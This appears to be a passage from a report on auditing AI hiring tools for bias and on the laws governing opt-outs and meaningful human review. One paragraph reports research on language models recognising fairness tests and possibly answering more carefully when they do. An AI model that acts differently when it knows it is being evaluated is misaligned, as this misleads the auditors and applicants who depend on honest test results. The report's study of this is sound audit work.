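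Small preferences for one writing model over another can still change who gets shortlisted. The researchers considered a worst case in which 25 of 50 candidates would be shortlisted. The stronger 25 wrote their letters with the least favoured model, a small free one that runs on a laptop, and the weaker 25 used a popular commercial one. About two of the stronger candidates lost their places because of the choice of model. About two more would have lost theirs even if everyone had used the same model, because scores vary and the letters change some rankings.

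Employers can reduce a model's preference for its own text. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore who or what had written the text, which cut GPT-4o's preference from 82% to 61%. Having GPT-4o vote alongside two small models that had little preference for their own text cut the preference to 30%. But an employer would first have to know about the problem, and a bias audit by race and sex is unlikely to reveal it, because people who use a free model are not a protected group.

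### A model that ignores names can still select groups unequally

A paired test measures whether the model's answer about the same person changes when a signal of their group membership changes. An impact ratio compares outcomes between real groups, whose members also differ in many other ways. A tool can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

Suppose a model ignores names completely but rejects anyone who has had a career break of more than a year. Two hundred men and 200 women apply, and more of the women have taken time off to look after children:

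| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| No career break of over a year | 160 | 112 |
| Advanced by the model | 160 (80%) | 112 (56%) |
| Answers that change when an auditor swaps the name | 0 | 0 |

The paired test finds no bias, but the women's impact ratio is 56% / 80% = 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. Whether the employer can defend this gap depends on whether a career break predicts job performance, which neither test measures.

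A model can also have a perfect impact ratio while discriminating against women. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the women are slightly better qualified, so a fair model would advance 50 men and 60 women. A model that rejects ten of those women because of their names will advance 50 of each. Its impact ratio is 1.00, but a paired test would find ten women whose result changes when their résumés carry a man's name.

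Gaebler and colleagues ran both tests on the same Texas applicants. When they counted only applicants who got the top score from GPT-3.5, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants. When they counted everyone with a 4 or a 5, White applicants did better. Both results were imprecise. Removing names and pronouns from the applications barely changed the impact ratios, so the differences between groups must have come mostly from the rest of the application. That text still contained enough clues to predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately, so hiding names is a weak safeguard against a model that responds to those clues.

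*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a way to connect the two tests. Its method neutralises the details that act as proxies for a protected group, scores the candidate again and records how much the score moved. The auditor can then identify the individual decisions that changed, which an impact ratio cannot do. But it is difficult to decide what counts as a proxy. In the example above, the method would flag the rejected women only if someone had already decided that a career break is a proxy for sex rather than a real qualification.

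### Why LLM decision aids are hard to audit

When the Northeastern team audited pymetrics, it could inspect the code and run finished models that always gave the same gameplay the same score. With an LLM decision aid, the prompt is part of the tool, and Karvonen and Marks found that changing one part of the prompt could make the racial gap appear or disappear. A recruiter who adds "only the top 10%" to a prompt may therefore be using a version of the tool that nobody has audited.

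The supplier can change the model as well. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.0 points in Gao and colleagues' test, while a larger Llama model released four months later showed no clear racial gap. An employer who switches from one to the other gets a different result with the same prompt. Suppliers also retire old models. Keita and colleagues could not include GPT-3.5 in their follow-up on names and wording because OpenAI had already retired it. If an applicant sues over a rejection from two years earlier, experts may be unable to rerun the model that made it.

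Several companies often supply parts of the same system. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that none of them can see enough to audit the whole. Suppose one firm's software extracts job histories from résumés and often misses foreign employers. Another firm's model scores the extracted text, correctly giving less credit for less experience, and the employer sets a cut-off at 70 points. Immigrants are then more likely to be rejected because their work abroad is missing. Yet each company could truthfully report that its own part passed a test, since the extraction software rejects nobody, the scoring model treats equal histories equally and the cut-off is the same for everyone.

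The employer usually can't inspect the vendor's model, and the vendor may not know what cut-off the employer uses. A yearly audit like New York's also misses any updates suppliers make between audits. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend auditing the complete system as the employer runs it and monitoring it continuously. The complete system is the right thing to audit, but auditing it requires suppliers to share information they now often treat as a trade secret.

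Written summaries are even harder to audit than scores because an auditor can't calculate a selection rate from them. A summary can affect a recruiter's decision by mentioning one candidate's leadership and another's kindness. When Keita and colleagues asked models for short recommendations, the models generally used more words about warmth and fewer about assertiveness for the female versions of the résumés. Most of this difference came from descriptive words the researchers had put into the résumés, and changing only the name rarely had a significant effect. But a recruiter would still read different descriptions of people with the same work history. To find out whether this affects recruiters' decisions, an auditor has to test how they respond to the summaries as well as what the model writes.

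A model's stated reasons don't help much either. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signal of race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either one. They had more success changing a model's internal activity by finding the patterns that differ between, for example, Black and White names and moving them to a neutral midpoint while the model ran. This cut the gaps between groups to under 2.5 percentage points in every setting they tried. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

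Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then answer more carefully. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, and the models always ranked all four equally. When the researchers asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness test in 89% of cases. But the models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may be the sensible answer to otherwise identical text. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of differing quality, the models described it as a fairness test in only 2% of cases and still showed no significant racial preference. So the models' recognition of the test probably doesn't explain the lack of bias in that study, although auditors should still use disguised tests.

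### Why they are also easy to test

Language models are much easier to audit than human recruiters or older tools, because anyone with access can query them as often as they like. Kline, Rose and Walters needed about two years to send their 83,000 applications. Gao and colleagues got more than 48,000 answers about race from each of 14 models. Morla and colleagues put the cost of their whole test at less than ten dollars per model.

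Because testing a model is inexpensive, a tester can run checks that are impossible with people, such as sending the same résumé 20 times to measure random variation, or showing a model one candidate under 40 names without the model remembering the earlier ones. Writing the test material is also getting cheaper. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a chain of LLM agents that writes neutral résumés and then produces variants that each add one signal of group membership. A tester can also plant a known bias in the results and see whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings and reliably detected gaps of a quarter of a place or more, but not smaller ones, so readers know roughly what that test could have missed.

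An employer could therefore keep a few hundred matched résumés and run them through its own system, with its real prompt and cut-off, every time it or a supplier changes something. This would take hours and cost far less than a yearly audit. It would catch a prompt or an update that suddenly makes names affect the results, but it would not replace the impact ratio, which needs real applicants. Outside researchers can test the same model for a few dollars, but they can't run this check for the employer because they don't have its prompt, and no law covered so far requires the employer to disclose it.

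## Opt-outs: the right to ask for another process

Audits and paired tests can find faults in a tool, whereas an opt-out lets the applicant avoid the tool but leaves it unchanged. Laws in Illinois, New York City, California and Colorado give applicants some say over automated assessment, but only California's includes a right to another process before the automated decision. The exceptions to that right probably cover most hiring tools.

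### What an opt-out needs in order to work

Suppose a company asks a deaf applicant to record answers to video questions, which software will transcribe and score. An opt-out helps this applicant only if all of the following are true:

- The applicant knows that software will do the scoring.
- They find out early enough to do something about it.
- The employer has another process to offer.
- That process gives them about as good a chance of getting the job.
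- Asking for it doesn't count against them.

It is easy to overlook the fourth condition. If a recruiter reads the opt-out applications only after filling the interview slots from the software's ranking, the other process exists but is worthless. None of the four laws appears to set a standard for how good the alternative must be. They compare as follows on the other conditions:

| | Illinois (video interviews) | New York City | California | Colorado |
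|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2020 | Enforced since July 2023 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| When the applicant learns of the tool | Before the interview | 10 business days before use, but a standing web notice is enough | At or before data collection | Before use; details only after a rejection |
| Must the employer offer another process? | No | No | Yes, with large exceptions | No, but a rejected applicant can ask for human review |
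| Ban on penalising people who ask | No | No | Yes | No |

### Illinois: consent with no alternative

The oldest of these laws covers employers that use AI to analyse recorded video interviews for jobs based in Illinois. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis*, the employer must tell applicants before the interview that AI may analyse it, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. The employer must not use AI to evaluate anyone who has not consented.

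Although a default of no AI sounds stronger than an opt-out, the section does not require employers to offer another assessment to applicants who refuse, or forbid employers to reject them for refusing. Applicants who refuse may therefore lose their chance at the job, and consent means little if that is the only alternative.

Before the governor signed the Illinois bill, the law firm Hunton pointed out in *Illinois Seeks to Impose Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the bill did not define artificial intelligence or provide for enforcement or damages. Illinois has since added a broader duty to notify applicants when AI is used in employment decisions. According to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, the state still had to write rules on when and how employers must give this notice.

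### New York City: a right to ask

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer's notice to "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation", but it does not require the employer to grant the request. This wording is likely why summaries sometimes describe the law as giving applicants a right to opt out.

The city's rule says the notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative process or a reasonable accommodation under other laws, "if available", but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection made clear that nothing in the rule requires an employer to provide an alternative process. An employer can therefore comply by telling applicants how to ask and then refusing every request, unless another law, such as disability law, requires it to agree. The department's answers to common questions mention only instructions for requesting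 an accommodation, not an alternative process.

The notice period also doesn't guarantee applicants time to ask for another process. An employer must give notice ten business days before using the tool, but a general notice on its careers page is enough, and it doesn't have to name a job. If an employer posts one in January and advertises a vacancy in June, it can score applicants the day they apply. An employer that emails each applicant instead has to wait ten business days before scoring them, so employers have a good reason to prefer the web page, which fewer people will read.

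Few applicants would have found even that, since only 13 of the 391 employers in Wright and colleagues' search had posted a notice.

### California: an opt-out with a large exception for hiring

California's rules on automated decisions come much closer to a real opt-out. The state approved them in 2025 (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025), and the duties on automated decisions begin on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compares California's rules with Colorado's.

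An employer must notify applicants before or when it collects the data it will feed to the tool. The law firm Littler lists what the notice must explain, including the tool's purpose, the data that affect its output and how the employer will use that output. The employer must also tell applicants how to opt out, what process they would then go through, and that it may not retaliate. As written, these requirements meet every condition except a guarantee that the other process is as good.

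Not every applicant gets this right, because the rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or personal data on 100,000 people or households. The rules also cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making, so an employer does not have to offer an opt-out if humans are involved enough in the decision.

Two more exceptions apply to the tools that remain. An employer can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. The applicant doesn't get to choose between them. An appeal is weaker protection for someone the software can't assess properly, because the software has already rejected them and the reviewer starts from that result.

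The other exception is specific to hiring and admissions. The employer owes neither an opt-out nor an appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess a person's ability to perform, and if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Vendors sell most résumé scorers and skills tests for this purpose. A tool that predicts how soon someone will quit may fall outside the exception, since staying in a job isn't the same as being able to do it.

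Applicants can't practically check whether a tool meets these conditions. Even the researchers who analysed four million pymetrics applications couldn't tell whether the games predicted job performance. Oddly, if a tool doesn't qualify for the exception because it discriminates unlawfully, the opt-out protects only the applicants who opt out, even though the employer shouldn't be using the tool on anyone.

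### Colorado: an explanation and a second look

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, in 2025 postponed its start from February to June 2026, and then replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that month, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law. The Colorado Attorney General's page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, still lists the new law's start date as January 1, 2027.

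The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no opt-out. An employer must give notice before it uses a covered tool, but a prominent public notice is enough. Most of the applicant's rights begin after a rejection. Within 30 days, the employer must describe in plain language the decision and the tool's part in it, and explain how to ask for more information. The applicant can then find out the tool's name, version and developer, ask to correct wrong personal data, and request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

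This tells applicants more about the tool than they learn in New York, where people often can't complain because they don't know which tool scored them. The right to correct data could also help some people a lot. If software missed the foreign employers on an immigrant's résumé, the applicant could probably have the record corrected, although the right does not cover the score itself.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require more detail. An employer that rejected someone partly because of a score would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. A vague reference to internal standards would not count as a reason. The law firm Ogletree Deakins expected the draft to strengthen reviewers' independence and their authority to override the tool. The department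 revised the draft in October, so the final wording may differ.

Timing is the main weakness. Suppose software helps an employer reject an applicant on January 4, 2027. The explanation may not arrive until February 3, and the applicant then has to ask for a review. The act sets no deadline for the review and does not require the employer to hold the job open, so the applicant could win the review and find that someone else has already started the job.

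"Commercially reasonable" also gives employers a lot of discretion. A right like this is practical largely because few people use it. An average pymetrics position drew about 2,400 applications, and the tool rejected roughly 1,000 of them. If 5% of those rejected asked for a review and each review took 20 minutes, a recruiter would need about 17 hours, which most large employers could manage. If all of them asked, the reviews would take more than 330 hours, and the employer would be doing the manual screening it bought the software to avoid.

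Colorado's law covers more tools than New York's. A tool is covered if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, even if the recruiter's own view counts for more. But the law excludes systems that only summarise or organise information for human review and produce no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. So, as in New York, an LLM decision aid that only writes summaries may fall outside the law, unless the state treats the choice of what to leave out as an inference.

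Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so applicants cannot sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an employer 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if it can be fixed. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work in 2026–27, based on two-fifths of one full-time post. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes the department's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. The Chamber objects that this promise isn't binding. Under this approach, an employer who mishandles one applicant's request for review is unlikely to hear from the state.

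### How many applicants ask, and what they get

Nobody appears to have published how many applicants asked for another process under any of these laws, or what happened to those who did. The audit summary that New York requires does not cover such requests. The California and Colorado rights have not taken effect yet.

Colorado's attorney general must report enforcement figures every January from 2028, but these will cover lawsuits and warnings, not applicants' requests. Employers there must keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years, so their private files will probably contain some data on requests. The most useful figures would be the number of requests, the number granted, and the selection rate of people who went through the other process. The selection rate is needed because an employer could grant every request and still hire none of the people who made them.

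### An experiment in which applicants could choose

The best evidence on what applicants prefer comes from a company that offered a choice voluntarily. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardised test.

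Of the applicants who could choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Those with lower test scores were more likely to pick it. Compared with human interviews, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers (about 9.7% of applicants, up from 8.7%), 18% more job starts, and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly. Recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

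The 78% figure is weak evidence of how many applicants would let a model decide. The AI asked the questions, but people judged the answers, whereas the laws above mostly cover software that scores or rejects applicants.

The experiment also made choosing a human unusually easy and low-risk. The firm offered both interviews side by side, both were ready to use, and the same kind of recruiter evaluated the result, so applicants had little reason to fear that choosing the human would hurt their chances. In most legal opt-outs, applicants have to find the notice, ask for something the employer would rather not provide, and guess how the employer will react, so a low number of requests wouldn't show that they are happy with the software. In the experiment, 22% chose a human. If an employer whose notice is hard to find on its careers page gets requests from 0.1% of applicants, the process probably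 explains more of the difference than applicants' preferences do.

### Accommodation: the stronger right

The Americans with Disabilities Act gives disabled applicants in the United States a separate right that doesn't depend on any AI law. An employer must provide a reasonable accommodation to a qualified applicant who needs one, unless this would cause undue hardship. The EEOC's *The ADA and AI* (2022) explained how these duties may apply to hiring software. An employer can't simply decline a valid request for accommodation, although a New York employer can decline a request for an alternative process.

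In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union and others filed a complaint against HireVue and Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency. They filed it on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and had applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, the promotion required a HireVue video interview, and Intuit refused her request for captions written by a person. Intuit later turned her down, it says, and gave her feedback that advised her to practise "active listening". The complaint also alleges that automated speech recognition works worse for deaf speakers and for people who speak English with an Indigenous accent or dialect.

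Both companies deny the allegations. Intuit has said that it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants, and HireVue has said that Intuit did not use HireVue's AI-based assessment in this interview. If HireVue is right, no algorithm scored the woman's speech, and the case is about captions and the video format. That would make it weaker evidence of biased scoring, but she still asked for a workable process before the interview and, by her account, did not get one. She knew about the problem, asked in time and had a legal right to support her request, which is more than most applicants have under the opt-out laws.

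### Whether individual choice can correct a group pattern

The main argument against relying on opt-outs is that the people affected by the worst problems in the hiring data cannot see them. A Black applicant to one of the 82 pymetrics positions with an adverse impact could not have known that this position differed from the hundreds of others.

Even applicants who guess correctly can't change their group's overall result much by opting out. Suppose 1,000 people from one group apply and the tool advances 360 of them. At the most selected group's rate, it would have advanced 600. If 2% of the group opt out and a human process advances 60% of those 20 people, about five more applicants get through, which reduces the shortfall from 240 to 235.

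Opt-outs can also improve a tool's audit results without improving the tool. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool would advance 500 men and 380 women, an impact ratio of 0.76. If 100 of the women it would have rejected opt out first, an audit that counts only the people the tool scored will use a rate of 380 out of 900 for women. That raises the ratio to 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. An auditor should therefore report how many people in each group opted out and what happened to them.

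Opt-outs serve people whom an aggregate measure would miss. A person who stutters may be one of three such applicants in a pool of 2,000, too few for any significance test to detect a problem. New York's audits don't cover disability. An applicant who stutters also often knows in advance why the tool is likely to misjudge them, unlike someone facing a hidden racial gap.

Both arguments seem right, because they concern different failures. Opt-outs are a poor remedy for a racial gap in a model's recommendations, which someone has to find in the data and fix in the tool. They work well when an applicant knows something about themselves that the tool can't take into account, provided the employer has to offer a real alternative. These applicants would probably benefit more from a narrow right to accommodation that employers must honour than from a general opt-out that employers can refuse. But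 to use that right, they usually have to disclose a disability to a company that hasn't hired them yet, and some will prefer to be assessed by the software.

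## What the law counts as human review

A California employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out from automated decisions if people are involved enough in making them, and a rejected applicant in Colorado can ask for a person to review the decision. How much either rule helps applicants depends on what the reviewers do. European courts and regulators have spent longer working out what counts as enough human involvement, because the EU's main rule on automated decisions stops applying once a person plays a real part in them.

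### Article 22 and the incentive to add a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) explains that European data protection authorities read the article as a general ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The article allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

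The word "solely" in Article 22 gives employers a good reason to add a person to the decision. An employer whose software rejects applicants by itself needs one of the article's exceptions. If a recruiter approves each rejection, and the approval counts as real involvement, the article doesn't apply.

Adding a human reviewer can also deprive applicants of an explanation. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. Metikoš (2023) points out in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited this right to solely automated decisions, although Austria's regulator had taken a broader view in 2020. Under the Amsterdam ruling, an applicant could demand an explanation of a ranking that nobody looked at, but not of one that a recruiter considered and followed. The EU's AI Act has since added a separate right to an explanation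 for decisions based on high-risk systems, which include most hiring tools.

According to Metikoš, European guidelines require human intervention to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, notes that human review has two roles in the law. It helps to determine whether a decision was solely automated, and organisations may also have to provide it as a safeguard. An employer could therefore offer every rejected applicant a careful human review and still have made the original rejections by software alone.

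### What Uber said its staff did, and what the court wanted to see

The most detailed European ruling on nominal review concerns four drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its software looked for signs of fraud, such as a driver cancelling many rides in a short time. Two members of its risk team then investigated. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that both had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, adds that internal protocols required staff to analyse facts beyond the software's output.

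As Uber described it, this is more review than most job applicants get. A lower court in Amsterdam accepted it in 2021, but only because the drivers had not contested that description. As EU Law Analysis (2021) explains, Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven, so the court never tested whether the staff worked as Uber said.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Summaries of the judgment describe several gaps in Uber's evidence:

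- Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decisions, according to BDK Advokati.
- It did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge the staff had. This comes from Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by the group that supported the drivers.
- The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side.
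- There were no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a driver before making a temporary block permanent, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.
- The messages to the three drivers did not say what they had done wrong.

Uber's own privacy statement also counted against it. Biber notes that it described the deactivation of users identified as fraudulent as an automated decision.

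The fourth driver lost. Uber had told this driver what behaviour led to the deactivation, and nobody disputed that a personal interview had taken place beforehand. The court thought this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. That is fairly weak evidence, because an interviewer can listen and then do what the software recommended. But an interview, which the other three drivers never got, at least gives the reviewer information that the software didn't have.

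Uber lost because it couldn't show what its staff had done in the three cases, though the court did not find that staff had ignored them. An employer that relies on human review therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did in the particular applicant's case, and a written policy requiring careful review is not enough.

The court ruled the same day on Ola, another ride-hailing company. That case was mainly about access to information, so it offers less guidance on what reviewers must do. WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the ruling does repeat the principle that oversight must be meaningful and not a token act. Drivers wanted to know how Ola used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, and the court ordered Ola to give them enough information to understand or challenge its decisions. Both companies argued that this would expose trade secrets, but the court held that trade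 secrecy did not justify withholding all information.

Uber was slow to comply with the rulings. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records €584,000 in penalty payments that October. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over other deactivations, including temporary ones for suspected fraud and permanent ones for low customer ratings. According to *Automated decisions*, a statement by the French regulator CNIL, these decisions involved a "complete absence of human intervention". Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, notes that Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human review. The fine offers little guidance on cases where a human had some part in the decision, because the authority found no human involvement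 to assess.

### When a score is itself the decision

Uber both ran the software and employed the reviewers. In hiring, a vendor often calculates a score and an employer acts on it, which makes it harder to say who made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar arrangement in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A loan applicant with a poor score asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, and the company explained only the basics, citing commercial secrecy. If only the bank's refusal of the loan counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain any more to the applicant under the rules on automated decisions. The bank would have to answer for the refusal, but it might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

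The court rejected that reading. A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* explains that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and that the score significantly affected the applicant. SCHUFA therefore makes an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on its score to establish, carry out or end a contract. The court was concerned that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by splitting the process between them.

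The court did not set a percentage for "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it relied on the German court's description of lending. In that description, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted from the judgment in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). The court did not require that a good score guarantee a loan.

The same reasoning could apply to a hiring vendor. If employers nearly always reject applicants with low scores, the vendor may be making automated decisions even though a recruiter at each employer formally makes the rejection.

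But "almost all" is harder to interpret in hiring, because most applicants are rejected anyway. Suppose 300 people apply and the employer interviews ten. If the recruiter ignored the ranking, about nine of the ten would come from the bottom 270, and the employer would still reject 97% of that group. A high rejection rate is therefore weak evidence by itself that the recruiter relied on the ranking. It would be stronger evidence if all ten interviewees came from the top 30, though a recruiter who read every file carefully might choose the same ten if the ranking were very accurate. To tell which happened, a court would need to know which files the recruiter opened.

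### The British and Californian tests

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone.

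The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as a move from a general ban to a more permissive system with safeguards. Employers can now automate many significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data. The definition of meaningful human involvement still matters to applicants, because an employer that wrongly believes its reviewers meet it might provide none of these safeguards.

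The ICO, the British regulator, published its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* in March 2026. It says reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand a system's logic, output, limitations and risks, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Designing or building the system doesn't count as human involvement, because it happens before any real decision and can't directly influence a particular outcome. Reviewers must also be able to change the result before it takes effect, as Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains.

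ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations have been inconsistent about meaningful human involvement. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe considers résumé screening and candidate ranking clear examples of automated decision-making. The firm expected final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

California's rules include a more explicit test. Human involvement requires a reviewer who does all of the following:

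- understands how to interpret and use the tool's output;
- reviews and analyses the output along with other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

The National Law Review and Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* describe these conditions. An earlier draft by the CPPA, the state's privacy agency, also covered tools whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision. Under that draft, even a careful recruiter might have had to comply if the score mattered enough to the decision. Under the final rule, the employer can rely heavily on a score as long as a qualified person really reviews it.

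New York City's exemption for human discretion depends on how much weight the employer gives the score. California's test is easier to check because it depends on what the reviewer knew, read and could do. But it sets no minimum review time and doesn't require reviewers ever to disagree with the tool.

The Dutch data protection authority may expect more. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) drew on court decisions, research and the regulator's own experience. The authority's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) introduced the final guidance, using online job applications as an example. Under that guidance, reviewers should consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). This could matter when an LLM decision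 aid has already processed the whole résumé. A recruiter who rereads it might notice a mistake but would need something else, such as a phone call or a work sample, to get new information.

### The EU AI Act and automation bias

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, treats most software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. Its oversight duties apply even if a person makes the final decision. This avoids the main weakness of the GDPR's Article 22, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

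Article 14 of the Act requires providers, usually the vendors, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. As *EU AI Act human oversight* explains, the organisation using the system must separately choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

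These duties were due to apply to hiring tools in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a particular psychological bias, automation bias, but naming it may not achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on providers and doesn't properly address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. It also finds the duty of awareness hard to enforce. If a vendor put a warning about automation bias above every ranking, recruiters would be aware of the problem but would have no more time to read the applications.

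### One recruiter, 300 applications and two hours

Suppose a recruiter in London has two hours to deal with 300 applications that an LLM has ranked, or 24 seconds for each. The recruiter is well trained and free to ignore the ranking, but opens only the top 30, spends four minutes on each, picks ten people to interview and rejects everyone else.

The result depends on which applicants we ask about. The same process would probably fare as follows under each test, supposing for the comparison that each law applied:

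| Test | The 30 files the recruiter opened | The 270 unopened files |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, as applied to Uber | Passes if records show what the recruiter contributed | Fails |
| SCHUFA | The ranking is the decision only if the recruiter draws strongly on it | The ranking is probably the decision |
| UK law | Probably passes | Fails |
| California | Passes if the recruiter weighs the résumé as well as the rank | Fails |
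| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably passes on the reviewer's role | Unclear |

Four minutes is enough to read a résumé and form an opinion, so the review of the top 30 could well be meaningful. Nobody considered the other 270 people. The recruiter chose to stop at 30, but on the ICO's reasoning that choice is part of designing the process, not a review of the person ranked 31st.

The AI Act is the least clear of the five because the recruiter could have opened any file and overruled the ranking. If Article 14 requires only that ability, the process may comply. But a regulator could reasonably argue that an employer who allows two hours for 300 files isn't giving the reviewer proper support.

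No test sets a minimum time, but 24 seconds on each file is too short for a proper review. The employer could instead have the recruiter read a random 20 of the 270, which would take another 80 minutes. This is a good way to check whether the model is rejecting strong candidates, but the other 250 rejections still wouldn't be human decisions unless the recruiter found a problem and went back to those files.

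The employer could give the recruiter 20 hours, which allows four minutes per file, or accept that the software rejects 270 people and provide the safeguards that UK law requires for automated decisions. The second option is cheaper and more honest than claiming that a recruiter reviewed everyone. Under EU law, the employer would also need to meet one of the exceptions to Article 22.

### Records that would prove a meaningful review

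None of the tests requires one particular form of proof, but the gaps in Uber's evidence suggest what an employer should keep. For each applicant, it could record:

- whether a reviewer opened the file, when, and for how long;
- the rank, score or summary that the reviewer saw, with the prompt and model version that produced it;
- what else the reviewer considered, including any contact with the applicant;
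- the reviewer's decision and a short reason that refers to this applicant.

The employer should also keep records of the reviewer's training, workload and written authority to depart from the ranking. Software can log much of this automatically. In the example, the log would show 270 unopened files, and the employer could not justify them by pointing to a policy document.

The override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers depart from the tool's advice, is also useful but easy to misread. If a tool gives wrong advice on 10% of applicants, the chance that 30 files contain no errors is only about 4% (0.9³⁰), so a reviewer who agrees with all 30 recommendations has probably missed something. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, that chance is about 55%, and complete agreement is little evidence of a missed error. Outsiders therefore need some idea of the tool's error rate before they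 can use the override rate to judge a reviewer.

Employers can test reviewers more directly by adding a few fictitious applications with wrong rankings and checking whether the reviewers notice. A reviewer who catches eight of ten such errors is contributing something beyond the software's ranking. Unlike a time log, planted errors also reveal a reviewer who keeps a file open for four minutes while doing something else.

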